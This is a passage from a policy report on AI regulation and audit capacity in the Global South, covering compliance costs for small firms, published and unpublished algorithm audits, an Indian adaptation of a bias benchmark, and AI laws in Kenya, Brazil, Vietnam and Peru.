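Exempt companies may pay more to raise money, because investors know less about them. They can buy an attestation voluntarily and advertise it, but GAO got mixed answers when it asked credit-rating agencies whether this would help. If attestations reliably saved small companies more in financing than they cost, those companies wouldn't have needed years of delays and a permanent exemption.

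In May 2026 the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, proposed widening the exemption so that only companies with at least $2 billion in public shares would need the attestation. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of public companies would then be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of the value of public shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the relief for young companies to be temporary and that the proposal would make it the permanent default.

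The 6.5% figure is a good argument for exempting small companies from a rule that protects investors, who can't lose more than they put in, but it would be a poor one for exempting small firms' credit-scoring tools, which mainly affect people who haven't invested in those firms.

### Beans for European supermarkets

Farmers in Kenya and Senegal who grow vegetables for Europe have faced a similar problem for over twenty years. European supermarkets want suppliers to hold a private certificate, now called GLOBALG.A.P., that covers pesticides, hygiene and record-keeping. No law requires the certificate, but an exporter may not find a buyer without it.

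There are two common views of such standards. In the "barrier" view, a small farm loses its market to a large one because it can't spread the cost of a pesticide store, training and an inspection over enough beans. In the "catalyst" view, the standard gives farmers and exporters a reason to modernise, and those who do gain customers who pay more.

A Kenyan experiment supports both. *Finding Missing Markets* (Ashraf, Giné and Karlan, 2009) evaluated DrumNet, a project that helped small farmers grow export crops and find buyers. Farmers' groups were randomly assigned to get the help or not, so that the results wouldn't be skewed by better farmers signing up. After a year, farmers who had newly switched to export crops were earning more. A year after the study ended, the exporter stopped buying because the farms didn't meet European requirements. Some farmers were left with crops they couldn't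 sell and loans they couldn't repay.

For *Trade, Standards, and Poverty*, Maertens and Swinnen (2009) surveyed companies and households in Senegal's vegetable export trade. Exports grew quickly even as standards tightened, but exporters moved from buying from small farmers under contract to growing vegetables on their own large estates. Poor households still benefited because the estates hired them, and the poorest gained more from these wages than from contract farming. The standards were therefore a barrier to small farms as businesses. Someone who cares mainly about poverty might still be content with that result, but someone who wants a country to have its own firms would not.

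Donors and exporters paid part of the certification costs for many Kenyan farmers' groups. Such support can keep small farmers in the market, although they face the same costs again when their certificates need renewing.

### Is safety good for development?

In the Brookings commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that spending on AI safety should speed up development. They reason that poorer countries have the least money to recover when technology fails, and that people and investors avoid technology they don't trust.

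The paper's main example of failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. The paper attributes this kind of failure to ignoring local conditions, such as natural hazards and a shortage of engineers. It contrasts Bataan with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety into its training and infrastructure programmes from the start. The paper's example of success is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing helped persuade people to use it.

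The Bataan plant is a good reason to consider safety before spending $2 billion. It offers little evidence on whether a twelve-person company can afford an audit, because a government paid for the plant and no small firm was competing to build it. M-PESA is a closer comparison, since the Nairobi firm's credit tool would use mobile-money records. But M-PESA belonged to Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, which could pay for good security and already had customers who knew its name. This fits the GDPR evidence, in which the big vendors gained trust.

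One of the commentary's figures is also clearly wrong. It puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of their GDP, or $4.12 billion. That would make the whole continent's GDP about $41 billion, less than Kenya's alone.

The general argument is still plausible, and Sarbanes-Oxley gives it some support, because companies that had to comply produced more cautious accounts. But a country can gain from safer products while its small firms lose. Wiaterek and colleagues write mostly about countries, and their argument doesn't explain how a small developer would pay for compliance.

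### What carries over to AI

The websites' behaviour is the pattern most likely to recur. A Spanish bank nervous about the AI Act could replace the Nairobi firm with a large supplier even if the firm has met every requirement. Subsidising the firm's paperwork wouldn't prevent that, but a certificate the bank recognises might, because the bank could rely on it instead of a famous name.

AI also seems likely to face a shortage of auditors, and it could last longer. The United States had an established accounting profession in 2002 and still ran short of auditors. AI auditing is much newer, and the largest developers can outbid everyone else for the people who know how to do it.

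The app figures probably overstate the effect of AI paperwork alone, because the GDPR cut developers' advertising income and raised their costs, while the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly add work. The Sarbanes-Oxley figures probably understate it. A company with $75 million in public shares is much larger than a firm of twelve, and it could escape the rules by going private without losing customers. The Nairobi firm can escape the EU's rules only by giving up its European sales or changing what its product does.

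The food cases may be the least encouraging for small AI firms. A Kenyan exporter that needs more beans than its own land can grow has a reason to help small farmers get certified, but a large software company can serve another hundred banks without buying anything from a smaller firm. The estates in Senegal also had to hire people who lived nearby, whereas a software company that wins the Nairobi firm's customers can do the work from anywhere.

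## Why are independent AI audits rare in the Global South?

Independent auditors have published fewer than twenty audits and assessments of AI systems in use in the Global South over the past decade, according to a July 2026 count by Eticas. Researchers know of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. One explanation is a shortage of computing power, specialists and accredited certifiers. Eticas, which performs audits itself, blames a lack of demand, because nobody with power over these systems has to pay for an audit or allow one. The evidence mostly supports Eticas on why so few audits have happened so far. But if governments began to require audits, the shortage of people to do them would probably become the main problem.

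### How Eticas counted

The Eticas paper by Galdon Clavell and Magaard defines the Global South as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It counts an examination as an audit only if it covers a particular system that is in use or close to it, and looks at that system's training data, behaviour or effects. It excludes journalism, advocacy and reports on whether a country is ready for AI. The table shows the main cases in the paper, including some it classifies as assessments or attempts.

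| System | Who examined it | How they got access | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, a hospital warning system in Brazil | Eticas | The developer volunteered | In full |
| Child-welfare risk score, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | The system's funder asked for an audit | No |
| Job-matching system, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | Eticas received the full matching records | No |
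| Teenage pregnancy prediction in Salta, Argentina | University of Buenos Aires | Researchers reconstructed the published method | Yes |
| Face recognition for finding fugitives in Buenos Aires | Technical experts | A court ordered it | Findings are public |
| Commercial face and speech recognition in India (three audits) | Academic researchers | The services were on sale | Yes |
| Welfare records system in Telangana, India | Amnesty International | Refused | Method and human rights findings only |
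| More than a dozen public-sector models in Chile | GobLab, a university laboratory | Government bodies cooperated | Case summaries |
| Thirteen systems in Africa and Asia-Pacific | Eticas, with the German development agency GIZ | Project teams volunteered | Assessment method only |

Independent audits in the Global South include a study of a Colombian welfare classification, done without access to its code or data, and an analysis of millions of Indian wage payments. No fully published audit was found in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

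The total depends on how one counts these cases. Only six are published audits in the strict sense: Robot Laura, the two from Argentina and the three from India. Adding the two unreleased audits and counting every other project once gives thirteen, which is within the paper's strict estimate of ten to fifteen. Counting each system in Chile and in the GIZ programme separately gives more than thirty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't describe a systematic search either, so someone else might find more.

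Audits look rare by any count. In Latin America, at least nineteen systems on this list have had some kind of outside examination, and about two-thirds of them are in Chile. If all nineteen were among the 234 known public-sector algorithms, they would make up about 8% of that total.

The paper's comparison with Britain is weaker because it cites a government study that counted firms selling AI assurance in the UK (524) rather than published audits. A count like this wouldn't include unpublished audits in either Britain or the Global South.

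### What Eticas found

Robot Laura monitors hospital patients' vital signs and warns staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned the audit, and Laura's makers took part voluntarily, according to the IDB.

The full report, IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), describes a small audit. Two researchers did it with advice from a university academic. They interviewed the company's staff in March 2021, and the bank published the results that December. For the statistics, the company gave the researchers 2,874 anonymised patient records from one hospital. Each record had seven fields: sex, age, ward, the predicted probability of death, the alert threshold, the resulting prediction and whether the patient died.

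Laura is designed to give too many warnings because missing a patient is worse than raising a false alarm. It predicted death for 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women, while 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died. The errors were worst for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whose deaths it predicted, 67.9% of the men died but only 39.3% of the women. It also missed deaths among women of that age at 1.43 times the comparison rate, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. Because younger women got both more false alarms and more missed warnings, a hospital could not fix both problems by changing the alert threshold. However, the results come from one hospital, and each hospital sets its own threshold.

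The child-welfare audit found more serious problems. A Latin American government uses the model to find children who may need protection. It draws on 280 variables, covers 3.9 million children and flags the 5% with the highest scores. The model predicts whether the authorities will separate a child from their family, though officials present the score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers chose this outcome because the model could predict it best, but using it means that children whose cases never reach the authorities count as safe.

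The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure called AUC. This means that if someone picks one separated child and one other child at random, the model ranks the separated child higher 94% of the time. That sounds excellent, but separation is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000, and the model caught only 73% of cases at the threshold that triggers alerts. At those rates, this is what would happen to 100,000 children:

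- The authorities would separate 300 of them from their families.
- The model would flag 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300.
- It would miss the other 81.
- About 4,780 of the flagged children, or 96%, would not be separated.

The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of both training and testing.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so outsiders can't check the findings. Even Eticas doesn't know whether anyone fixed the model. The job-matching audit, which covered more than 25,000 job seekers, hasn't been released either.

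The thirteen GIZ assessments, done between 2022 and 2026, were lighter. They covered systems such as a landslide warning tool in Rwanda, a cashew disease detector in Ghana and a farming-advice chatbot in Kenya and India. The assessors reviewed documents, data and code, questioned the developers and reported risks and possible fixes. Most of the systems were at an early stage, so many fixes were cheap. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, Eticas recommended balancing the data between men and women and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them. The farming chatbot's developers had checked its answers carefully but had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model reads.

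A team that made every recommended fix got no certificate, contract or easier funding in return.

### The case for a shortage of capacity

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, by Dias, gives the fullest account of what auditors in poorer countries lack. The non-profit Partnership on AI published the report in February 2026, and it draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

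Many of them named computing power as a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's capacity in large AI chip clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Renting chips from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on how powerful they are. Dias also cites Stanford's HELM test suite, which took $38,001 in access fees and 19,500 hours of chip time to run on 30 models. Running HELM now takes less money and chip time, since auditors can use a much shorter version.

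Skilled people are also scarce. An audit may need a statistician, a lawyer and someone who knows the field where the AI is used, such as lending or medicine. Training is expensive, and many who complete it leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

Public budgets are small too. Dias puts initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The comparable figures for national AI safety institutes are $82 million in the United States, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. The American figure comes from a budget request to Congress, so the institute may not have received that amount.

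Data protection laws can also make testing harder. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, has had to use federated learning, which leaves data on local devices, together with blockchain cryptography. Both are difficult and expensive. Dias argues that anonymising the data would protect privacy just as well for a fraction of the cost, but that Kenya's law and other countries' limits on moving data abroad rule this out.

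Anonymising the data was enough for the Laura audit, which needed only seven fields per patient. Anonymising the child-welfare model's data would be much harder, because 280 facts about a child could identify the child even without a name. The Laura auditors made a similar point about the product itself, which labelled patients by bed number next to their medical details.

### Where the certifiers are

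Recent announcements about accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, come almost entirely from rich countries:

- Canada's accreditor had approved its first certifier by September 2025, according to IAF (2025), the international association of accreditors.
- The British certifier BSI holds accreditations from the UK, the Netherlands and the United States, according to BSI (2026).
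- The American board also approved DQS, which has its base in Frankfurt, according to DQS (2026).
- Italy's accreditor approved the French company Bureau Veritas, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).
- The joint Australian and New Zealand body had approved four certifiers by September 2026, as reported by Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

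These announcements aren't a complete list, but they are consistent with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's finding that nearly all the accreditors, certifiers and certified organisations were in the Global North. India's accreditor had only recently begun preparing to approve certifiers for the standard.

The lack of local certifiers probably raises prices more than it prevents certification, because certifiers sell across borders. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), for example, carried BSI's announcement to South African readers. The gap may narrow, since even rich countries are new to approving AI certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, came out only in 2025, and Canada had to use a draft to approve its first one.

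One of Dias's interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to start certifying AI. More certifiers would help a software exporter that needs a certificate to show a foreign customer, but they would do little for the children in the welfare system because they don't test models.

### Adapting an English bias test to India

Even a team with enough money and staff may find that the standard tests don't fit its country. For example, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is in English and reflects American stereotypes. Its questions describe two people and ask which one did something, such as committing a crime. Some questions don't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that names one person anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

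BBQ covers race, religion and disability, among other things, but not caste. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts it to India.

1. They collected Indian stereotypes. An open online form drew 241 responses, and they kept the stereotypes that at least three people mentioned. They added others from published research, looked for evidence that each was common in India, and ended up with 307.
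2. They went through BBQ's templates, the sentence patterns that produce its questions. They dropped the race categories and 16 other templates, such as one about Jewish people and greed, a stereotype they considered rare in India. They changed another 20, for example by replacing an American supermarket with an Indian one, and kept 164 as they were.
3. They wrote 139 new templates, including 25 about caste. One tests the stereotype that members of the Baniya caste are business-minded. Some versions name the caste, while others only use surnames that Indians associate with it, such as Agarwal and Goyal.
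4. Two people who knew Indian society checked every new template. Their agreement was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
5. They filled in the templates to make 49,108 English examples, then used software to translate them into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. The software also translated each example back into English. If the result differed too much from the original, a human translator corrected it.
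6. They added a new way of scoring the answers.
7. They ran the test on five families of models.

The new score was needed because the older one can miss stereotyping altogether. The older score takes the number of times a model picks the stereotyped group, subtracts the number of times it picks the non-stereotyped group, and divides the result by the number of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Fifty ask who did something bad, and it always picks the stereotyped group. The other fifty ask who did something good, and it always picks the other group. The older score is (50 − 50) ÷ 100 = 0, which looks perfectly fair. The new score counts all 100 answers as stereotyped and gives 1.

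The new score also has a weakness, because a poor result can reflect weak ability as well as prejudice. A model that picked at random from the three possible answers would score about 0.33.

Testing in Indian languages clearly changed the results. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the older bias score for Google's Gemma model rose from 0.025 in English to 0.15 in Bengali. The Indian model Sarvam scored close to zero on the original BBQ but showed bias on the Indian version, perhaps because its training data had included the original questions.

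Tomar and colleagues also report that bias was generally higher on the Indian test than on BBQ, even in English. In one exception, the older score for Meta's Llama on age questions without enough information to answer was 0.55 on BBQ but −0.04 on the Indian test.

About half of the final templates came unchanged from BBQ, so adapting a test can be much cheaper than writing a new one. But the other half needed people who knew the country. *ASTRA*, a study of AI risks in India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), points out that many Indians use initials to hide their caste. An auditor who sorted loan applicants by surname would miss them.

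Auditors also need local people to translate the test material. In 2025, agencies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other countries tested models in ten languages. According to Dias, they concluded that automatic translation was not good enough.

The Nairobi firm could follow the same steps for ethnic groups in Kenya, where a surname can also reveal a person's background. That would help it test the Swahili explanations its model writes, but not the credit scores.

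### Do auditors lack capacity or customers?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that people would learn to audit AI systems if someone with power over those systems required audits and paid for them. They think the development banks and foundations that pay for many of these systems could start by making audits a condition of funding. As evidence that a requirement can change behaviour quickly, they cite medical journals, which in 2005 began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in advance. Registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. But registering a trial is far easier than auditing an AI system, so it would probably take longer to train enough auditors.

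They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, because Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Their argument also rests largely on Eticas's own projects. Dias's report thanks two people from Eticas, including Galdon Clavell, so it isn't fully independent of theirs.

Part of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of audits. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities can take expensive chips and rare expertise, and even the lightest proposed audit of a frontier developer could cost $300,000. The statistical part of the Laura audit needed a table with 2,874 rows and seven columns, which an ordinary laptop can handle. A shortage of chips can help explain why few African teams test frontier models, but not why nobody audits a welfare score. Testing a chatbot falls somewhere in between,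 because it requires access to a language model and questions in the right language.

If lack of capacity were the main obstacle to auditing systems already in use, audits should be most common where skilled people are plentiful, whether or not anyone requires audits. If the problem were mainly lack of demand, audits should appear wherever someone orders or pays for them, even in places with few local experts.

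India is a good test because it has many capable researchers. Tomar and colleagues built their benchmark at an Indian university and ran it mainly on models small enough for modest hardware. Yet the three Indian audits in the Eticas count all examined commercial services that researchers could test from outside. Amnesty International tried to audit a government system in Telangana but didn't get access, a problem that more chips or training would not have solved.

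Elsewhere, audits have happened when someone required or funded them. A court ordered the examination of Buenos Aires's face recognition system. GIZ arranged assessments in Uganda, Rwanda and Ghana, where Eticas had found no published audits. New York City's law on hiring tools, though weakly enforced, led to at least 116 audits that researchers could collect. One of Dias's interviewees said that in the Global South, mainly companies with foreign clients get their AI checked, because of rules such as the EU AI Act.

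Chile also fits this explanation. GobLab's director sought money from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory, and the project began with public procurement, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. GobLab has since assessed more than a dozen government models. However, it was already part of a university, so the money added to existing expertise.

The budget figures that Dias presents as a lack of capacity also suggest that governments gave safety low priority. India's $2 million for trust and safety is about 0.16% of its $1.25 billion AI programme, and Brazil's $7 million is about the same share of its roughly $4.25 billion plan. The safety budgets and the AI programmes may cover different periods, but both governments had money for AI and chose to spend very little of it on checking whether the systems were safe. This argument doesn't apply to the poorest countries,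 which have no billion-dollar programme to take the money from.

The small Eticas projects show that a small outside team can find serious faults using ordinary data, but not that cost is unimportant. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the work inexpensive but give no prices or staff hours. The thirteen GIZ teams volunteered, and most of their systems were at an early stage, so these cases are weak evidence of what it would cost to audit a large system whose owner resists. Eticas also says it works cheaply because it has done several hundred audits and assessments, experience that a new firm in Kampala or Dhaka wouldn't have. Eticas began in Spain, so its projects show that a funder can bring in an auditor from abroad, not that local auditors are available.

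Besides money, an audit needs someone with the authority to open the system to auditors and publish the results, and someone able to act on them. The child-welfare audit had a sponsor and broad access to data, but its findings stayed secret for six years, and Eticas still can't name the country. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe weak public institutions as the hardest constraint they meet, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can take it to the village.

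A sudden audit requirement could also overwhelm the few available auditors, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did in the United States. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that rules requiring expensive, highly specialised auditing could hold back India's start-ups and public agencies. If Kenya required an audit of every credit tool without helping to pay for audits or train auditors, the Nairobi firm would have to compete with banks and foreign software companies for the few specialists.

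## What do governments in the Global South require of AI developers?

Most governments in the Global South ask AI developers to follow principles, and few require an audit. The main exceptions are Vietnam, whose AI law took effect in March 2026, and Peru, which has a binding decree. Elsewhere, a small developer's binding duties usually come from older laws on data protection or employment.

### What the Global Index on Responsible AI measures

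The broadest comparison, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), examined laws, strategies and government actions in 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Developed economies averaged 55 points out of 100 and developing economies 27. The index follows a UN classification, so its Global South includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

A country's AI policy on 17 topics, such as children's rights and impact assessments, makes up 60% of its score. Civil society's involvement makes up 10%, and the other 30% reflects general conditions such as the rule of law and the price of devices. A country loses points if its government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten people's rights.

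Part of the gap between North and South therefore has little to do with AI rules. If, for illustration, Northern countries averaged 80 on general conditions and Southern countries 45, that difference alone would account for 10.5 of the 28 points. A country can also score high without demanding much of developers. Nigeria came first in Africa and 38th overall, mainly for its work on AI literacy and children's rights, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*.

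Since the index's first edition, the average number of topics that a country's policies cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The South grew faster in percentage terms, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Southern countries accounted for 203 of the 306 topic additions that the index recorded, though they also make up 98 of the 135 countries.

Most of the new policies can't be enforced. In the South, 78% of cases rest on non-binding documents, compared with 42% in the North. Worldwide, the index's summary classes 164 of 215 recent frameworks as non-binding. (A later chapter says 150 of 197, but both come to 76%.)

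Much of the difference in binding rules between North and South comes from the EU AI Act. The index counts the Act separately in each of 21 member states, which accounts for 51 of the 76 new binding protections in the index. Without those, the North gained 16 and the South nine.

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 45% of Southern cases and 66% of Northern ones. Implementation can mean as little as a training course, so a developer in a country that implements its AI policy may never be inspected. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops to carry out their policies, but only 28 had independent oversight bodies and 23 had standards or certification schemes.

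### Six approaches compared

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who is covered | Audits or assessments | Small firms | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary | Developers and deployers | None required | No duties to be spared | None for the guidelines themselves |
| ASEAN's AI guides | Voluntary | Organisations that develop or deploy AI in Southeast Asia | Risk assessment recommended | No duties to be spared | None |
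| African Union's AI strategy | Advice to governments | Member states | None required of developers | Not applicable | None |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | In force | Organisations that handle personal data | Impact assessment if the risk to people is high | Some of the smallest need not register | Data Protection Commissioner |
| Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, not yet law | Developers, distributors and deployers | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Simplified rules | A new regulatory system, if Congress creates it |
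| Vietnam's AI law | In force, with deadlines in 2027 for high-risk systems | Vietnamese and foreign organisations active in Vietnam | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Help with costs, but no general exemption | Ministry of Science and Technology |

India's technology ministry published AI guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, one of which favours innovation over restraint, and conclude that existing laws can deal with most harms for now. India's data protection law is stricter. The government can designate organisations that handle a lot of data, or especially sensitive data, and these organisations must then assess their impact and hire an independent auditor. These duties begin in May 2027 under rules issued in November 2025. The government can also exempt start-ups from some of the law, so the audit requirement will probably fall mainly on large companies.

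The regional documents require even less of developers. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a guide to AI governance in 2024 and another on generative AI in 2025. The first includes a risk assessment template that small firms can use for free. The African Union's strategy, adopted in 2024, encourages governments to write their own policies and laws. Neither organisation prevents its members from setting stricter rules, and Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a binding law less than two years after the first guide.

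### Kenya: old laws with new uses

Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 promotes chatbots in local languages and the preservation of Kenyan culture. As a strategy, it sets national goals and requires no new paperwork from the Nairobi firm.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a twelve-person firm that develops a credit tool to assess the tool's impact before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If a lender lets the tool decide alone, a rejected applicant can ask for the decision to be reconsidered. Kenya excuses some organisations with fewer than ten employees from registering with the data protection commissioner, but this firm is too large for that exemption.

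The commissioner can fine a company up to 5 million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a Kenyan firm with €500,000 in revenue, the maximum would be €5,000, about a twentieth of what it might spend preparing for the EU's rules. A fine that small won't ruin a start-up, but it may not be enough to deter carelessness.

Other countries have also put binding rules on AI into broader laws, which a developer who searches only for "AI laws" would miss. Adams and colleagues point to Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, which lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to step in. Uruguay's 2025 law on platform work entitles workers, such as delivery riders, to a written explanation when an algorithm suspends them.

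### Brazil: a bill that keeps waiting

Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill PL 2338/2023 on December 10, 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk and would require an impact assessment for high-risk systems. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation.

Senators had already softened the bill. The rapporteur changed provisions that would have raised costs for business, focused the governance duties on high-risk systems and added a simplified regime to encourage experiments, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*.

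The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has taken much longer. Its AI committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025, summarised by the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and needed a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On October 1 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

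A small developer in Brazil has no duties under the bill yet and can't be sure what the final duties will be. It is also undecided who will enforce them, because a separate government bill would create the national system for regulating AI.

### Vietnam: a binding law with a narrow list

Vietnam's AI law covers both Vietnamese and foreign organisations and has no revenue or compute threshold. The *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam, 2025) sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The provider classifies its own system and notifies the science ministry before launch if the risk is medium or high. index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains that only systems need classifying, so a laboratory that publishes only a model doesn't have to classify it.

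In *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, lawyers writing for the privacy association IAPP call the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. Its structure does look European, but its list of high-risk systems is quite different from the EU's. Of the list's 46 entries, 31 concern transport, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The list covers six sectors, and hiring isn't one of them.

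Credit scoring is on the list, but only under narrow conditions. According to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a credit system is high-risk only if all of the following are true:

- It makes the final decision to approve or reject the loan.
- No credit officer independently approves that decision.
- The loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank.

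If the Nairobi firm sold its tool to a Vietnamese lender whose loan officers made the decisions, the tool would not be high-risk, though it would be in Spain. Staying out of the high-risk category spares a small developer a lot of work, but the loan threshold leaves out the smallest loans, which poorer people are more likely to need. A lender could also avoid the rules by having an officer click "approve" on every score. That shouldn't count as independent approval, but an inspector would have to detect the practice to enforce the rules.

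Only six of the 46 systems need certification by an outside body. Four involve government decisions about ethnic or religious groups, such as automatically stopping someone's benefits. The other two are surgical robots that treat patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and certain large-scale biometric systems used in court cases. Providers may assess the remaining 40 themselves, including self-driving vehicles, although other safety laws may still apply.

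Government agencies have a separate duty to carry out impact assessments. An agency that runs a high-risk system, or one that significantly affects people's rights, must write a report on the risks and must normally publish it.

Vietnam helps small firms instead of giving them a blanket exemption. The state is supposed to help pay for their assessments and provide free templates. A firm that has already assessed a system's use of personal data can reuse that assessment for its risk classification, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Firms can also apply to test products in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which the authorities may relax some rules.

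The law could still be expensive for a small organisation that buys AI. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if the deployer followed all the rules. It can recover the money from the provider only if the provider has agreed to that. A savings cooperative that lets software approve large loans would need such a clause in its contract, but a supplier big enough to pay might refuse to accept it.

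Peru's 2025 decree covers 13 of the index's 17 policy topics, more than any other binding framework in the Global South. It requires a human rights impact assessment before high-risk AI is used in employment, education or essential services. A small firm selling hiring software would therefore have to do an assessment in Peru that isn't required under Vietnam's list.

### The case for light rules

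People who want light rules worry about losing investment as well as the cost to small firms. A country trying to attract its first AI investors has good reason to fear a drop in investment like the one in Europe after the GDPR.

Brazilian businesses disagree about what would give them certainty. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, argues that the Senate's bill promises predictability but could reduce it. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, points out that having no AI law also creates legal uncertainty. A short, clear law might suit a small firm better than waiting years for a long one.

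Light rules at home do little to help an exporter, which still has to meet its foreign customers' requirements. Voluntary rules can also put firms that follow them at a disadvantage. If the Nairobi firm pays to test its tool for bias and a rival doesn't, the rival can charge less, and lenders may not be able to tell which tool is fairer.

### The case for binding protection

Rachel Adams, who heads the organisation behind the index, told Financial Nigeria that "Responsible AI cannot be secured through principles alone". She wants enforceable duties, independent oversight and accessible ways to seek redress. Her argument is strongest where people have few other options. Someone in a rich country who is wrongly refused a loan may be able to try another bank, complain to an ombudsman or hire a lawyer. A market trader with only one lender nearby may have none of these options, and a voluntary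 principle gives her no grounds to sue.

But weak courts and regulators also make binding rights harder to use. For honest small firms, an unenforced law may be worse than a guideline, because they pay to comply while others ignore it. Where enforcement is weak, a simple duty to explain a refusal and have a person reconsider it might help the trader more than a certificate she never sees.

Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had themselves used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Only 18% of countries require the government to publicly disclose its own algorithms. Regulating public agencies first would protect people without putting every start-up under the same rules, though firms that sell to the state would have to supply some of the information. Chile has taken a step in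 this direction with guidance for public buyers that covers bias and algorithmic auditing.

### Should foreign suppliers come first?

Governments could also start by regulating the foreign companies that dominate their markets. An editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026) argues that imported AI often works worse for local languages, darker skin and some ethnic groups, and that countries can become dependent on it anyway. Rules for large suppliers could address these problems without burdening local start-ups.

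Vietnam's law requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to have a legal contact in the country. Those whose systems need outside certification must have a local office or authorised representative. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems can get legal protection during approved tests.

Brazil is considering a bill that would give its competition authority more power over large digital platforms of "systemic relevance", according to *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (Vilanova, 2026). Deputies were still negotiating it in mid-November 2026. AI rules could use the same size-based design, which would mostly reach foreign giants without naming them, though the bill itself isn't an AI law.

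Regulating only foreign technology companies would miss harmful systems made or commissioned locally. Such a rule might not have covered the child-welfare model that Eticas audited, which served a Latin American government. A foreign supplier can also leave a small market if complying with the rules costs more than it earns there, and local firms then lose a model they build on.

Fear of American retaliation may also discourage governments from regulating AI developers. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, along with ethanol and deforestation. The next month, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Neither dispute was about an AI law, and the reported reasons for the delay to Brazil's AI bill are domestic.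 But a government that exports heavily to the United States could reasonably expect retaliation if it imposed strict rules on American AI companies.

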